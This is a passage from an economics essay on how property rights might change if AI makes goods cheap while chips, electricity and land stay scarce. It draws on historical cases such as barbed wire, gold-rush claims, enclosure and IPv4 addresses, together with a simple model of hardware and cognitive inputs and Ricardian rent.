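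Cheap sensors would help such groups as much as private owners, since Ostrom's fourth condition is about monitoring. *Contracting and the Commons*, which compares Libecap with Ostrom, argues that trust and clearly defined rights can partly substitute for each other. If machines make records much cheaper but trust stays as hard to build, groups would probably rely more on records. This could let common ownership work among people who have never met.

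Krier points out that overhunting depends on a second rule, that hunters keep what they catch. If everyone shared the catch, nobody would gain by overhunting, but people would be tempted to let others do the work. Automation would make that temptation unimportant, at least for the work itself. People would still have to decide how much to invest and how to divide the output. Ostrom's second condition, which ties benefits to contributions, would also be hard to apply, because most members would contribute nothing needed for production.

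### Very cheap goods and scarce inputs

Each theory has different implications for goods that AI makes very cheap and for inputs that stay scarce, such as chips, electricity and land.

| | Very cheap goods | Scarce inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Demsetz | Exclusion ends once it costs more than it saves, and survives if its cost falls as fast as scarcity | Stronger and more exact ownership, private or state |
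| Barzel | Owners stop charging for many features but keep control of the place or system that supplies them | Owners claim more features separately, and some gaps always remain |
| Libecap | Sellers who earn money from exclusion defend it after it has stopped being useful | Long disputes over allocation, which those with influence tend to win |
| Ostrom | Groups need few rules, as with fish and small game at Chisasibi | Common ownership can last if a group can keep outsiders away and govern its members |

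On all four accounts, access to chips and electricity will be restricted in some way, because they are rival and already cheap to meter. The accounts differ over who would hold the rights. Ostrom's work suggests that common ownership is a real possibility, but her seventh condition is that the government lets the group keep what it has. The James Bay trappers also lost control when outsiders arrived during a price boom.

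For very cheap goods, the main disagreement is between Demsetz and Libecap, and Libecap's view seems closer to how sellers behave. A company that earns a dollar a year from each of a million customers, for something that costs almost nothing to supply, would lose a million dollars a year if it stopped charging. Each customer would gain only a dollar a year, and a million people are much harder to organise than one company.

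## How ownership changed when resources became scarce or cheap

Economists have studied several cases in which a resource became more valuable, or easier to guard, while little else changed. These cases are a better test of the comparison of gain and cost than the fur trade, because researchers can date the change and find places it barely affected.

### A cheaper fence on the plains

In the 1870s a farmer on the American plains could hold valid title to a field and still lose the crop to someone else's cattle. English common law made the owner of the animals pay for such damage, but American states mostly expected farmers to fence the animals out, and a farmer without a "lawful fence" had no formal right to compensation. Wooden fences in Iowa cost about a dollar a rod (16.5 feet) in 1871, and much of the prairie had no trees. Joseph Glidden, an Illinois farmer, patented a practical barbed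 wire in 1874, and by 1885 a wire fence cost less than 30 cents a rod.

*Barbed Wire* (Hornbeck 2010) measures the wire's effect by comparing counties with different amounts of woodland, using 377 counties in six plains states. Farmers could cut their own rails in counties where about 6% of the land was wooded, so the wire should have changed little there and a lot in counties with no trees. Between 1880 and 1900, the share of farmland that was ploughed or otherwise improved rose by 19 percentage points more in the treeless counties. The two groups had followed similar paths in the 1870s, and they did so again after 1900, when every new fence was wire.

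Crop yields in the treeless counties also rose 23% more during the 1880s. All of that gain came from crops that cattle ruin, such as corn and wheat, while yields of hay, which cattle damage less, didn't change. This is good evidence that the fence worked by keeping out other people's animals. Hornbeck estimates that the rise in land values was worth about 0.9% of national income in 1880.

Changing the law did much less than barbed wire to encourage farmers to improve their land. Nebraska made livestock owners liable for damage to unfenced crops in 1871, yet over the next ten years its treeless counties fell further behind in improving their land. They caught up in the 1880s, after barbed wire arrived. The right to compensation was worth little to farmers because they had to find the animal's owner and make that person pay.

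Barbed wire also helped farmers manage their own herds, and Hornbeck accepts that his estimates include some of that benefit. He thinks it was small, because treeless counties specialised in either crops or cattle, not both. The figure for land values also leaves out ranchers' losses from no longer being able to graze animals on open land. The wire protected whoever put it up, whether or not they held a deed. Some of the new fences were illegal, and rivals fought "fence-cutting wars" over them until the late 1880s.

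### Claims in the California gold camps

In California, gold-bearing land became more valuable while the means of guarding it stayed the same. James Marshall found gold at Sutter's mill on 24 January 1848. Less than three weeks later the American military commander, Colonel Richard Mason, who evidently hadn't heard the news, abolished the Mexican mining law. He put nothing in its place, so thousands of armed men dug on federal land with no law governing who could dig where.

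Nearly 10,000 people joined the California gold rush in 1848. Umbeck (1977), in *The California Gold Rush*, found no agreement from that year that gave a miner the exclusive right to a piece of ground. Miners worked in small groups, shared the gold, and moved upstream when a spot became crowded. In 1849 nearly 40,000 people landed at San Francisco, and the camps began to measure out claims. A miner could hold 30 feet square near Nevada City, and a claim on one stretch of the American River was 15 feet of river front. A miner who stopped working a claim for more than a few days usually lost it.

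The sequence fits Demsetz's theory, but Umbeck thinks the theory overlooks that people spend more on stealing land and on arguing for a bigger share as it becomes more valuable. The cost of ownership therefore rises along with the gain, and ownership will appear only if the cost rises more slowly, which he assumes it does.

He argues that the miners divided the land according to their ability to use force. In nearly 200 mining agreements that he collected, miners had settled the terms by majority vote. If they were about equally skilled with guns, he argues, the larger side would have won a fight. On one river bar, the first arrivals had taken generous claims, but the newcomers far outnumbered them and voted to cut each claim to 40 feet, which the holders had to accept. In a 1981 article, *Might Makes Rights*, he extended the argument to predict smaller claims on richer ground, since more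 men would be willing to fight for a place there.

Historians have offered a simpler explanation for the sizes. McDowell (2012), in *Gold Rushes Are All the Same*, describes the earliest claims as barely more than a right to go on using a hole. The first codes allowed between 10 by 10 and 15 by 15 feet, about the space one miner needed to dig. Both explanations predict small and roughly equal plots, so finding equal plots doesn't favor either one. The river bar is better evidence for the role of force, or at least of numbers, but it is the only case Umbeck found in which outsiders outnumbered a whole district. Few records survive, because miners never wrote down many of the 1849 agreements and fires destroyed most of the others.

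The claims were less secure than the word "ownership" implies. Clay and Wright (2012), in *Gold Rush Legacy*, point out that most miners were looking for a few very rich deposits and worked a claim only long enough to see whether it was one. Miners usually got a claim by "jumping" it, which meant taking over ground that the last miner seemed to have abandoned. Of the 52 mining codes they studied from 1850 to 1852, 42 required the holder to keep working the claim, but only 4 defined abandonment. In their earlier paper, *Order Without Law*, they found that this led to constant insecurity and lawsuits.

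If force does explain the miners' equal shares, those shares depended on the miners being equally able to use force. People who own robots and people who don't would probably not be equal in that way. A later section discusses what the stronger side would do.

### Enclosure in England

Before enclosure, English villagers owned strips scattered across large open fields and shared the pasture and meadow under customs that manorial courts could enforce, so the land was never open to everyone. Enclosure replaced this system with separate, consolidated farms. At first it needed the agreement of every landowner. According to NBER's *Enclosure of Rural England Boosted Productivity and Inequality*, Parliament began around 1700 to accept enclosure petitions from the owners of three-quarters of an area's land by value, regardless of what the other residents wanted.

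*The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures* (Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer, 2024) covers about 3,600 parishes around 1830, of which 1,163 had enclosed by an Act of Parliament. Simply comparing enclosed and unenclosed parishes would be misleading, because the parishes that applied were probably the ones with the most to gain. But many bills failed on technical points, which committees of local members of Parliament checked. The paper therefore predicts whether a parish would enclose from the success rate of petitions from nearby parishes, which would have faced similar committees.

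One study found that enclosure raised wheat yields by 45% in parishes whose decision to enclose depended on their petition's chances of success. For the average parish, the estimated effect was 75% to 78% smaller, or about 10%. Enclosure also raised the Gini coefficient of land values by 0.22, against an average of 0.74. The coefficient measures inequality from 0 (all equal) to 1 (one person has everything). Enclosed parishes had better roads and grew more turnips, which restored the soil but which farmers in open fields could adopt only by agreeing with their neighbours.

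These results count against common ownership, since the open fields had rules and members, as Ostrom's successful commons did. But an Act ended common rights, brought scattered strips together and laid out new roads all at once, and Heldring and colleagues say they cannot isolate the effect of private ownership. The economist William Summerhill, in *Comment on Heldring, Robinson, and Vollmer*, points out that the study looks at parishes at a single date, 1830. The study's second test follows individual plots over time and finds that rents rose by about 25%, but higher rent may come from bigger harvests or from a landlord taking more of the same harvest. The economic historian Robert Allen argued in the 1980s that enclosure mainly moved income from farmers to landowners, since open-field farms in his data were about as efficient as enclosed ones.

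The three-quarters rule removed the obstacle Libecap identified, the need to win over those who would lose, but not everyone was compensated. Some common rights were hard to prove, so their holders got nothing, and small owners who couldn't pay the costs may have had to sell. Enclosed parishes lost more of their people to migration, and these migrants were more likely than others to go to industrial areas. They could at least look for paid work there, which people would not be able to do if machines did every job.

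### The first farms and the first tax collectors

Hume thought that people invented property because it was useful. In *Coevolution of Farming and Private Property during the Early Holocene* (2013), the economists Samuel Bowles and Jung-Kyoo Choi ask how private property could have started when it and farming each depended on the other. Mobile foragers almost certainly shared their food, and nobody would clear and plant a field if the whole band could eat the harvest. But the foragers couldn't switch to private ownership first, because wild game and scattered plants are too hard to guard. Farming also wasn't productive enough to be worth adopting despite the sharing. Bowles estimated in 2011 that the first farmers got no more food from an hour's work than foragers did.

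Bowles and Choi built a computer model of small groups in which some people share food, some keep what they have and respect what others have, and some share and punish those who refuse. In most runs nothing happens for thousands of years. Occasionally a group contains enough people who respect possession just when farming becomes possible, and then farming and property spread together. Farming spreads in the model because crops, houses and tame animals can be marked and defended, not because they are plentiful. The simulation can show only that this could have happened, and there is little evidence to check it against because rules about sharing leave few archaeological traces.

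Joram Mayshar, Omer Moav and Luigi Pascali argue in *The Origin of the State* (2022) that kings and tax collectors arose where crops were easy to seize, whereas the usual explanation is that farming produced a surplus to feed them. Farmers harvest wheat or rice all at once and have to store it, so a tax collector knows when to come and what to take. Cassava is harder to seize because it can stay in the ground until the family wants it and rots soon after harvest. Using a standard database of several hundred pre-industrial societies, the three economists compared places where the soil and climate favoured cereals with places that favoured roots and tubers. Cereal growers had more levels of political authority above the village, while more productive land had no similar effect.

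The main worry is that land suited to cereals may differ in other ways that help states form, such as being easier for an army to cross. Many of the societies in the database were also described by outsiders in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, long after the first states. The Inca empire arguably supports the theory, even though people in the Andes lived largely on potatoes. Andean farmers froze and dried their potatoes so that they kept for years, and the Inca state filled storehouses with them.

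If both studies are right, the form of a society's wealth is a better guide to its institutions than the amount. In form, chips in a data centre resemble grain in a barn, since both are harder to hide than model weights.

### Music and software

Recorded music has come closer than any other product to the abundance Hume imagined. Since the file-sharing service Napster opened in 1999, anyone with an internet connection has been able to copy a song perfectly for almost nothing. Songs still have owners, so abundance alone does not end ownership.

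Copyright in recordings grew stronger instead. In 1998 the US Congress added 20 years to the term of copyright and made it illegal to break the digital locks on copies. Courts shut Napster down in 2001. Income from recorded music fell by roughly 40% between 1999 and 2014, according to the IFPI, the record companies' global trade body. Subscription streaming then revived it to $29.6 billion in 2024, still well below the 1999 peak after inflation. The companies had moved from trying to charge for each copy to charging for access, and a subscriber can now hear nearly everything for a monthly fee of about what a single album used to cost.

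To test how much musicians need copyright as an incentive, the economist Joel Waldfogel built an index of music quality from critics' lists of the best albums. He found no decline in quality after Napster, even though income had collapsed. This suggests that the incentive was weaker than the industry claimed, but it doesn't show that the income never mattered, because recording and distributing music also became much cheaper in those years.

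The 20-year extension is harder to defend, because it also covered existing works, which no reward can encourage anyone to create. When the law reached the Supreme Court, seventeen economists, including Kenneth Arrow, Ronald Coase and Milton Friedman, filed a brief against it. They calculated that even for new works, the extra years raised the present value of an author's expected earnings by less than 1%. Libecap's theory would predict a law like this one, which the court upheld in 2003.

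Some of the income moved to things that nobody can copy, such as concerts. The economist Alan Krueger found that average concert ticket prices in the United States rose by 82% between 1996 and 2003, while overall prices rose by 17%. He argued that musicians had kept tickets cheap to sell albums, and stopped when albums no longer paid. But ticket prices began to climb around 1997, before Napster existed, which doesn't fit his explanation well.

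Software companies such as Microsoft kept their programs under copyright, which Congress explicitly extended to software in 1980, and charged for licences. Other programmers gave their code away. *The Value of Open Source Software* (Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou, 2024) estimates that rewriting the most widely used free code once would cost about $4 billion, and that it would cost $8.8 trillion if every company that uses the code had to write its own version. The second figure overstates the code's value, because companies would share or buy code before each rewrote it.

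Businesses built on free code make their money from other things, such as support. IBM bought Red Hat for $34 billion in 2019 because customers paid for its support, even though anyone could copy its main product. Companies tend to restrict their code when others make the money from it. The database company MongoDB tightened its licence in 2018 because it objected to cloud companies selling its free software as a service.

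### Internet addresses

Every device that communicates directly over the internet needs a numerical address. IPv4, the version of the addressing system that spread in the 1980s, allows about 4.3 billion addresses. That seemed limitless at the time, and the engineers who kept the register gave blocks for free to nearly any institution that asked. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology received more than 16 million addresses.

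The central pool of IPv4 internet addresses ran out in February 2011. That year the bankrupt telecoms company Nortel sold 666,624 addresses to Microsoft for $7.5 million, or $11.25 each. The regional registries had long insisted that addresses were not property and that nobody could sell them freely, but they adapted by writing rules for transfers. In 2017 MIT disclosed that it had never used 14 million of its addresses and said it would sell 8 million of them, with Amazon as a buyer. The price passed $50 an address around the start of 2022, though it has fallen since. Amazon now charges its cloud customers half a cent an hour for each public address, or about $44 a year.

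People came to own internet addresses by asking for them early, when requests were free. No one at MIT in the 1980s was acquiring them as an investment. The method of allocation seemed too trivial to argue about, but it determined who would be paid thirty years later. The same thing is very likely happening now with some input to AI that is still easy to get.

In the 1990s, engineers designed a plentiful replacement, IPv6, which has about 340 trillion trillion trillion addresses. Registries hand them out in enormous blocks for little more than a membership fee, and there is no real market in them. Even with so many addresses, registries still record who holds each block, because two networks that used the same address would disrupt each other's traffic. The old addresses have kept much of their value because a network that moves entirely to IPv6 can't easily reach the many that haven't. By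 2025, only about half of Google's users were connecting over IPv6.

### How far the cases carry over to AI

Exclusive rights did not disappear completely in any of these cases of abundance. In 1848, when gold land was abundant, miners hadn't yet created exclusive rights to it, and within a year it was no longer abundant. Copyright owners used the law to keep music and much software scarce. Free software and IPv6 addresses come closest to fitting the abundance argument, and in both cases the people who gave them away either earned their living elsewhere or had no income to protect. These examples are selected, though, and rights that lapse quietly attract fewer studies than rights people fight over. For example, owners of New England ponds once sold the right to cut winter ice, and refrigeration made that right worthless without anyone abolishing it.

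Music should be easier to make abundant than meals or houses, which use up energy and materials even if robots do all the work. If companies can keep charging for songs, they probably won't have to stop charging for houses. Owners of AI models can also exclude people more easily than record companies could, because they can run the models on their own servers and never hand over a copy, whereas everyone who bought a CD got a perfect copy of the master.

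One difference favours the view that AI would dissolve property institutions. The public accepts copyright partly because musicians need to earn a living. If machines wrote the songs and the software, that justification would disappear, and voters might be less willing to pay for the police and courts that enforce the remaining copyrights. The 1998 extension is a reason not to count on this, since Congress lengthened copyright on older works without needing that justification.

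Most of the measured benefits in the older cases came from people's willingness to work and invest. A plains farmer planted corn because a fence would protect it, and a villager could try turnips after enclosure without asking the neighbours. Part of this benefit disappears when machines do the work, though whoever pays for the next power station would still want assurance of getting the money back, unless a government built it. The estimates for barbed wire and enclosure are therefore a poor guide to how much private ownership would add to output in an automated economy. They are better evidence about who ends up with the resource, because a cheap fence or a three-quarters vote would still let some people shut others out.

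## Compute and energy as scarce inputs

If machines did all the work, a bridge design or a legal opinion would cost about as much as the computer time that went into it. That might be very little, but somebody would still have to build, house and power the chips. Anyone who expects property to become pointless has to assume that chips, buildings and power also become plentiful. Growiec and colleagues have a simple model of what happens when thinking becomes plentiful faster than machines do.

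### When thinking gets cheap and hardware doesn't

The model has two inputs. Hardware, K, is everything that does something physical, from chips and robots to ordinary factory equipment. Cognitive input, S, is the instructions that hardware follows, whether people or AI systems supply them. Output, Y, is

**Y = (αK^θ + (1 − α)S^θ)^(1/θ)**

Here α, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight of hardware in production, and θ measures how easily one input can replace the other. Growiec and colleagues take θ to be below 0. That makes the inputs gross complements, which means that income shifts to whichever one stays scarce. If θ were above 0 they would be gross substitutes, and income would shift to whichever one piled up. As long as each input earns roughly what it adds to output, the hardware owners' share of income is

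**α(K/Y)^θ**

If α = 0.5 and θ = −1, output is 2KS/(K + S). With one unit of each input, output is 1 and the hardware owners get half. If AI then raises the cognitive input to 9 while hardware stays at 1, output rises to 18/10, or 1.8, and the hardware owners' share of output rises to 0.5 × 1.8, or 90%.

The hardware owners' income has risen from 0.5 to 1.62, though they haven't bought any more machines. The suppliers of thinking provide nine times as much as before but earn only 0.18 in total, down from 0.5, so the price of a unit of thinking has fallen 25-fold. These suppliers are in the same position as Trammell and Patel's oasis owners after everyone had started digging. More thinking would add little, because output in this example can't exceed 2 with one unit of hardware.

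The hardware owners' gain shrinks if somebody builds more hardware:

| Hardware (K) | Thinking (S) | Output | Hardware owners' share | Income per unit of hardware | Income per unit of thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 9 | 1.8 | 90% | 1.62 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 9 | 4.5 | 75% | 1.13 | 0.13 |
| 9 | 9 | 9 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The result depends on the sign of θ. With θ = 0.5, the same jump in thinking from 1 to 9 would take output to 4 and cut the hardware owners' share to 25%. Growiec and colleagues assume that θ is negative and don't estimate it. The assumption is hard to fault for physical work, since an AI that knows everything about welding still can't weld without a robot. It is weaker for work that produces only information, where a better program that answers a question with a tenth of the computing would replace nine chips out of ten.

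For the hardware share to approach 100%, as they predict, thinking must keep outgrowing hardware indefinitely. Elsewhere in the same paper, they assume that the two grow at the same rate in the long run. If the rates were exactly equal, the share would stop rising, perhaps at 90%, and the other 10% would go to whoever owned the AI software rather than to workers.

### Who owns the chips

The hardware that AI needs most directly is compute, meaning AI chips and the data centres that hold them. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's widely used H100 chip. Google has the most, with around 25% of all the compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* About three quarters of Google's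 total consists of TPUs, chips that it designs itself. The other four depend mostly on Nvidia.

These figures involve some guesswork. Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's statement that its top four or five customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. It divides that half among them using analysts' estimates, then checks the result against what each company spends. The data also exclude some chips. An error of a few percentage points would leave the five companies well ahead of everyone else, though it could explain part of the rise since 2024.

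A company can have the right to use chips without owning them, as a tenant does with a building. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, have mostly rented theirs. Epoch AI thinks the leading developers probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, although their use is growing faster than the total.

Some arrangements split the rights further. When a customer reaches Anthropic's models through another company's product, Anthropic counts the whole payment as its own revenue, pays for the chips and gives the other company a share. Until 2026 OpenAI counted only 20% of such revenue and didn't pay for the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, which describes both arrangements, adds that a developer may be unable to switch these chips to its own research. So a company can earn income from a chip without any say over its other uses. The cloud companies keep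 the right to exclude, which may be why OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly interested in owning compute, as Epoch AI notes.

Governments own little of this hardware. Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and colleagues found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that companies' share of the computing power in AI supercomputers rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. About 75% of the computing power they traced was in the United States and 15% in China. They could trace only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity, so all these shares are rough.

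A government can control chips it doesn't own. Since October 2022, companies have needed the US government's permission to send the most advanced AI chips to China, so the government in effect holds part of the right to transfer them. In December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the proceeds, which would give the government income from those chips as well.

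### Narrow points in the chip supply chain

The companies that own most of the compute are buying more of it very quickly. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet (Google's parent company) up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The four had spent about $410 billion between them in 2025. According to the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), five technology companies now invest more, largely in data centres, than the whole world invests in producing oil and natural gas. (The IEA is the International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy.)

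That money doesn't turn into chips straight away because the supply chain depends on a handful of companies. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that sells the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses them to make most of the leading AI chips. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of the high-bandwidth memory that has to sit beside the processor. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory into one unit. The IEA lists memory and packaging among the bottlenecks that will take years to clear.

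The companies at these bottlenecks earn the most unusual profits. Nvidia has kept roughly half of its revenue as profit in recent years because its customers couldn't get enough comparable chips from anyone else. Economists call this income a quasi-rent because it lasts only until other suppliers can expand, unlike the income from owning the only harbour on a coast. A chip factory takes several years to build, so a quasi-rent can make a company's owners extremely rich even though it is temporary.

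Google has already avoided one supply bottleneck by designing its own chips, called TPUs, but it still needs outside factories to make them and memory to run them. A buyer who avoids Nvidia's prices can therefore end up paying more to chip manufacturers or memory suppliers.

### Electricity and the queue for the grid

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, which projected 950 terawatt-hours for 2030, or around 3% of the world's demand. Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, reports that the IEA's World Energy Outlook, published in November 2026, raises the 2030 figure to about 1,000 terawatt-hours in a scenario based on governments' stated policies.

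Data centres use only 3% of the world's electricity, so the difficulty is getting a very large supply to one place quickly rather than a global shortage. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, counts 93 large AI sites in the outlook with a planned capacity of around 50 gigawatts, about the peak demand of the United Kingdom. Running at full capacity all year, they would use about 438 terawatt-hours, nearly as much as every data centre in the world used in 2025. Eastmoney (2026), a Chinese financial news site, reports that in some of the main growth markets the planned data centres would need more power than everyone there now uses at peak times. Asianet Newsable (November 2026) lists Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland among the places where plans far exceed what the grid can support.

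Developers won't build all of these projects. Some file the same plan in several places to see which utility answers first, so the queues overstate demand. But the IEA's central projection for 2030 has stayed close to the one it made in 2025, even though spending on AI has soared. The IEA attributes this to bottlenecks in the energy and technology supply chains.

Its list includes gas turbines, transformers (which change voltage), grid connections and new transmission lines. Some data-centre developers in the United States are avoiding the wait for a grid connection by burning gas on site. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* cites the IEA's estimate that 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas plants could supply data centres by 2030. Orders for turbines to power data centres rose 70% in 2025, so these developers now face a wait for turbines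 instead.

Part of the scarcity comes from rules and management. More than 2,500 gigawatts of projects, including wind and solar farms, batteries and data centres, are waiting for grid connections worldwide. According to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*, better grid technology and more flexible rules could make room for up to 1,600 gigawatts of them in the near term. This would require a different way of deciding who may connect and when they may draw power, but no new minerals or inventions.

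A place in such a queue is a claim to a scarce resource, even if it isn't called property. MIT got its 16 million internet addresses by asking early, and a developer who applied for a grid connection in 2021 may hold a place that a rival in 2026 can't get at any reasonable price. Technology companies are also reserving the power itself. They account for around 40% of corporate power purchase agreements, which are long-term contracts for a plant's output, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*.

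Electricity also differs from chips because a data centre's owner has to keep buying it. Kitson reports that natural gas should supply around 60% of the electricity for data centres in the United States by 2030, and coal nearly half for AI data centres in China. The owners of the gas fields that supply data centres therefore earn income for as long as the chips run. Solar panels and wind turbines need sites but no fuel, and in the European Union renewables should meet around 70% of data centres' electricity needs.

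### How far competition could reduce the rents

The best reply is that people can build more chips, turbines and transformers, unlike oases, and high profits attract suppliers. In the table above, tripling the hardware cuts the income from each unit by about 30%, and once hardware has caught up with thinking, income per unit returns to its original level. Something similar has already happened to individual chips. The hourly price of renting an H100 fell by more than half between 2023 and 2025 as supply grew and newer chips arrived.

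AI itself is also getting cheaper rapidly. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about $300 per thousand questions in January 2025 and about 40 cents per thousand less than 18 months later.

The leading developers also cannot keep their lead for long. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by about four months since January 2026 on an index that combines many benchmarks. If that continues, owning a particular model is worth a great deal for a few months and little afterwards.

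These are strong reasons to doubt that the owners of AI software will collect the income from AI permanently, but they apply less to the owners of hardware. A 13-fold fall in the cost of a benchmark score is what we would expect from a large rise in S, which in the model shifts income towards hardware. The electricity figures are consistent with this, as people have responded to cheaper AI by using far more of it. The IEA finds that the energy needed per query has fallen steeply, yet electricity use by AI-focused data centres grew by about 50% in 2025 and is on course to triple by 2030.

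Free models may even help the hardware owners. Someone who downloads open weights still needs hardware to run them, and for a large model that usually means renting chips from a cloud company. The makers of open-weight models could end up making the same complaint about cloud companies that MongoDB did.

Another problem with relying on competition is that it removes rent but not the ordinary return on owning something useful. The share formula already describes a competitive market, in which each input earns what it adds. Even if chipmakers competed so hard that a chip sold for exactly what it cost to make, its buyer could still charge for its use. If machines made the chip, its price would go to the owners of other machines and of raw materials, and workers would get none of it.

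Competition could also make hardware cheap enough for ordinary people to own. A family with its own robot, solar panels and a computer that could run a good model would depend much less on anyone else's data centre. Their property would matter more to them than it does now, since they would live off it. Whether most families could afford this depends on how wealth is distributed when wages disappear.

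### Which bottleneck comes next

In the model, the owners of the slowest-growing essential input gain the most, so the inputs' relative growth rates matter. Epoch AI's Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimate that the world's capacity to produce tokens, the small chunks of text that models process and generate, is growing three- to fourfold a year. Spending by the four big cloud companies was on course to rise by about 80% in 2026. Data centres' electricity use grew by almost 20% in 2025, and a doubling by 2030 would mean growth of roughly 15% a year.

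Electricity is growing much more slowly than computing power, so improvements in efficiency have to make up the difference. According to Morales, the AI boom's bottleneck is the power grid rather than chips. That looks right for the next few years, at least where companies most want to build, although memory and packaging are also in short supply. This suggests that some of the income now going to chip companies will move to whoever holds power plants, turbines and grid connections.

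After that, money could become the limit. The leading developers have increased their compute faster than the total supply has grown by taking a larger share of it, which they can't keep doing once they have most of it. Epoch AI points out that continued scaling would then need faster growth in chip production. Capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and if it rose by 75% a year for three more years it would pass $5 trillion, more than 4% of the world's present output. The IEA warns that data-centre growth is sensitive to market sentiment, and investors who lost confidence in the returns could end the boom long before the turbines ran out.

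All of these limits apply to an economy in which people still do most of the work. Elon Musk's loop, in which robots supply their own inputs, would remove many of them. Robots could build transformer factories around the clock, and AI engineers could redesign the grid.

In the model's earlier example, each unit of hardware produces close to 2 units of output a year when thinking is practically unlimited. As a rough illustration of the loop, suppose the owners reinvest a fifth of that output and a tenth of the hardware wears out each year. The stock then grows by about 30% a year (0.4 − 0.1) and doubles in under three years. After 25 years there would be about 700 times as much hardware, which is abundance by any ordinary standard.

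Hardware would still not be free. A robot that is assembling a solar panel can't also bake bread, so anyone who wants it to bake has to pay its owner. Each unit of hardware would earn close to 2 a year at the end of the 25 years, as it did at the beginning, because thinking stays ahead of hardware throughout. If thinking stopped growing, hardware would catch up and earn less, as in the lower rows of the table, but the owners of the thinking would earn more. The two inputs never both become worthless in the model, because somebody always has a use for more output.

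The loop would also slow as it ran short of things robots can't make, such as ore and sites for the panels. Permits could slow it sooner. The IEA reports that the number of data-centre projects is already straining planning and regulatory systems, and faster robots wouldn't speed up a town council's decisions unless the council delegated those decisions to machines.

### Owning, watching and seizing compute

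The chips in a data centre sit in one guarded building, and customers reach them through accounts that the owner can close in a second. Excluding people costs the owner so little that the gains from ownership would exceed its costs even if compute became many times more plentiful.

Compute is also easy to monitor. The 93 sites in the IEA's count draw an average of half a gigawatt each, as much power as a city uses, and their buildings and power lines are hard to hide. Growiec and colleagues note that because electricity meters already exist, taxing the energy that automation uses would be simpler than taxing robots. A government could also use the meters to find out who has a large cluster.

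Governments can probably keep track of the largest clusters, but not of every chip. Unlike land, a chip worth tens of thousands of dollars can be carried in a suitcase. In December 2025, US prosecutors described a network that had smuggled, or tried to smuggle, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips to China and elsewhere.

A government could occupy a data center on its territory in an afternoon, before the owners could move tens of thousands of chips out. It might struggle to use the chips, though, because they need a constant supply of electricity, cooling, spare parts and skilled operators, and foreign suppliers might refuse to repair anything. The owners could also have erased the models that ran on them.

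Chips also lose their value quickly, and cloud companies write them off over about five or six years. Mayshar, Moav and Pascali argued that rulers preferred grain to cassava because grain keeps longer. A data centre looks more like cassava in this respect. If a government seized one and couldn't buy new chips, it would have fairly ordinary computing power by the early 2030s, while its rivals used machines several generations newer.

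Whoever seized compute would need the whole supply chain to keep the advantage, including the chip factories, their suppliers and the power stations. No country has all of it. The United States has most of the data centres and designs most of the chips, but it depends on Taiwan to make them and on a Dutch company for the machines that print them. This division protects owners today, since a government that took their chips could lose access to the next generation. It would protect them much less if robots could rebuild the entire chain inside one country.

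## Land, raw materials and goods whose supply is fixed

Even robots that could build every machine in the supply chain would need land. David Ricardo's *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817) analyzes what happens to landowners when more people and equipment have to share the land.

### Ricardo's theory of rent

Ricardo used "rent" to mean only the payment for the soil itself, not for any buildings or drains on it. Suppose three plots yield 100, 90 and 80 quarters (an old measure) of grain for the same outlay. While there is more of the best land than anyone needs, nobody pays rent for it. Once the population grows and farmers have to start on the second plot, a farmer is equally well off working that plot rent-free or paying 10 quarters to use the best one, so the owner of the best plot can charge 10. When farmers move on to the third plot, the rent of the best rises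 to 20 and the second begins to earn 10, though the owners have done nothing to cause this.

The same thing happens when people put more equipment on one plot. In Ricardo's example, the first £1,000 of capital brings in 100 quarters of grain, the second 85 and the third 75. Competition pushes the return on every £1,000 down to what the last £1,000 adds, and the landowner collects the difference. The table below replaces his sums of money with identical robots and adds a fourth robot, which brings in 60.

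| Robots on the plot | Output | Income of each robot | Landowner's rent | Rent as a share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 185 | 85 | 15 | 8% |
| 3 | 260 | 75 | 35 | 13% |
| 4 | 320 | 60 | 80 | 25% |

The fourth robot is as capable as the first but has less land to work with. Landowners do not face the fate of Trammell and Patel's oasis owners, because hardly anyone can make more land.

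Ricardo also showed that better methods can lower rent. Four portions of capital that yield 100, 90, 80 and 70 quarters of grain produce 340 in total and a rent of 60. Suppose a new manure adds 25 to each. The first three portions now produce 345, so if people still want only 340, the farmer can withdraw the fourth, and rent falls to 30. AI would probably both improve methods and multiply machines. Ricardo expected rent to recover only after the population had grown, but in an automated economy it could recover without population growth, because the robots would also need sites and power.

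### Korinek and Stiglitz on land and machine workers

The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz studied this problem in a model of AI that replaces workers. Output comes from capital, K, and labour, which is the sum of human workers, H, and machines that do the same work, M:

**Y = F(K, H + M)**

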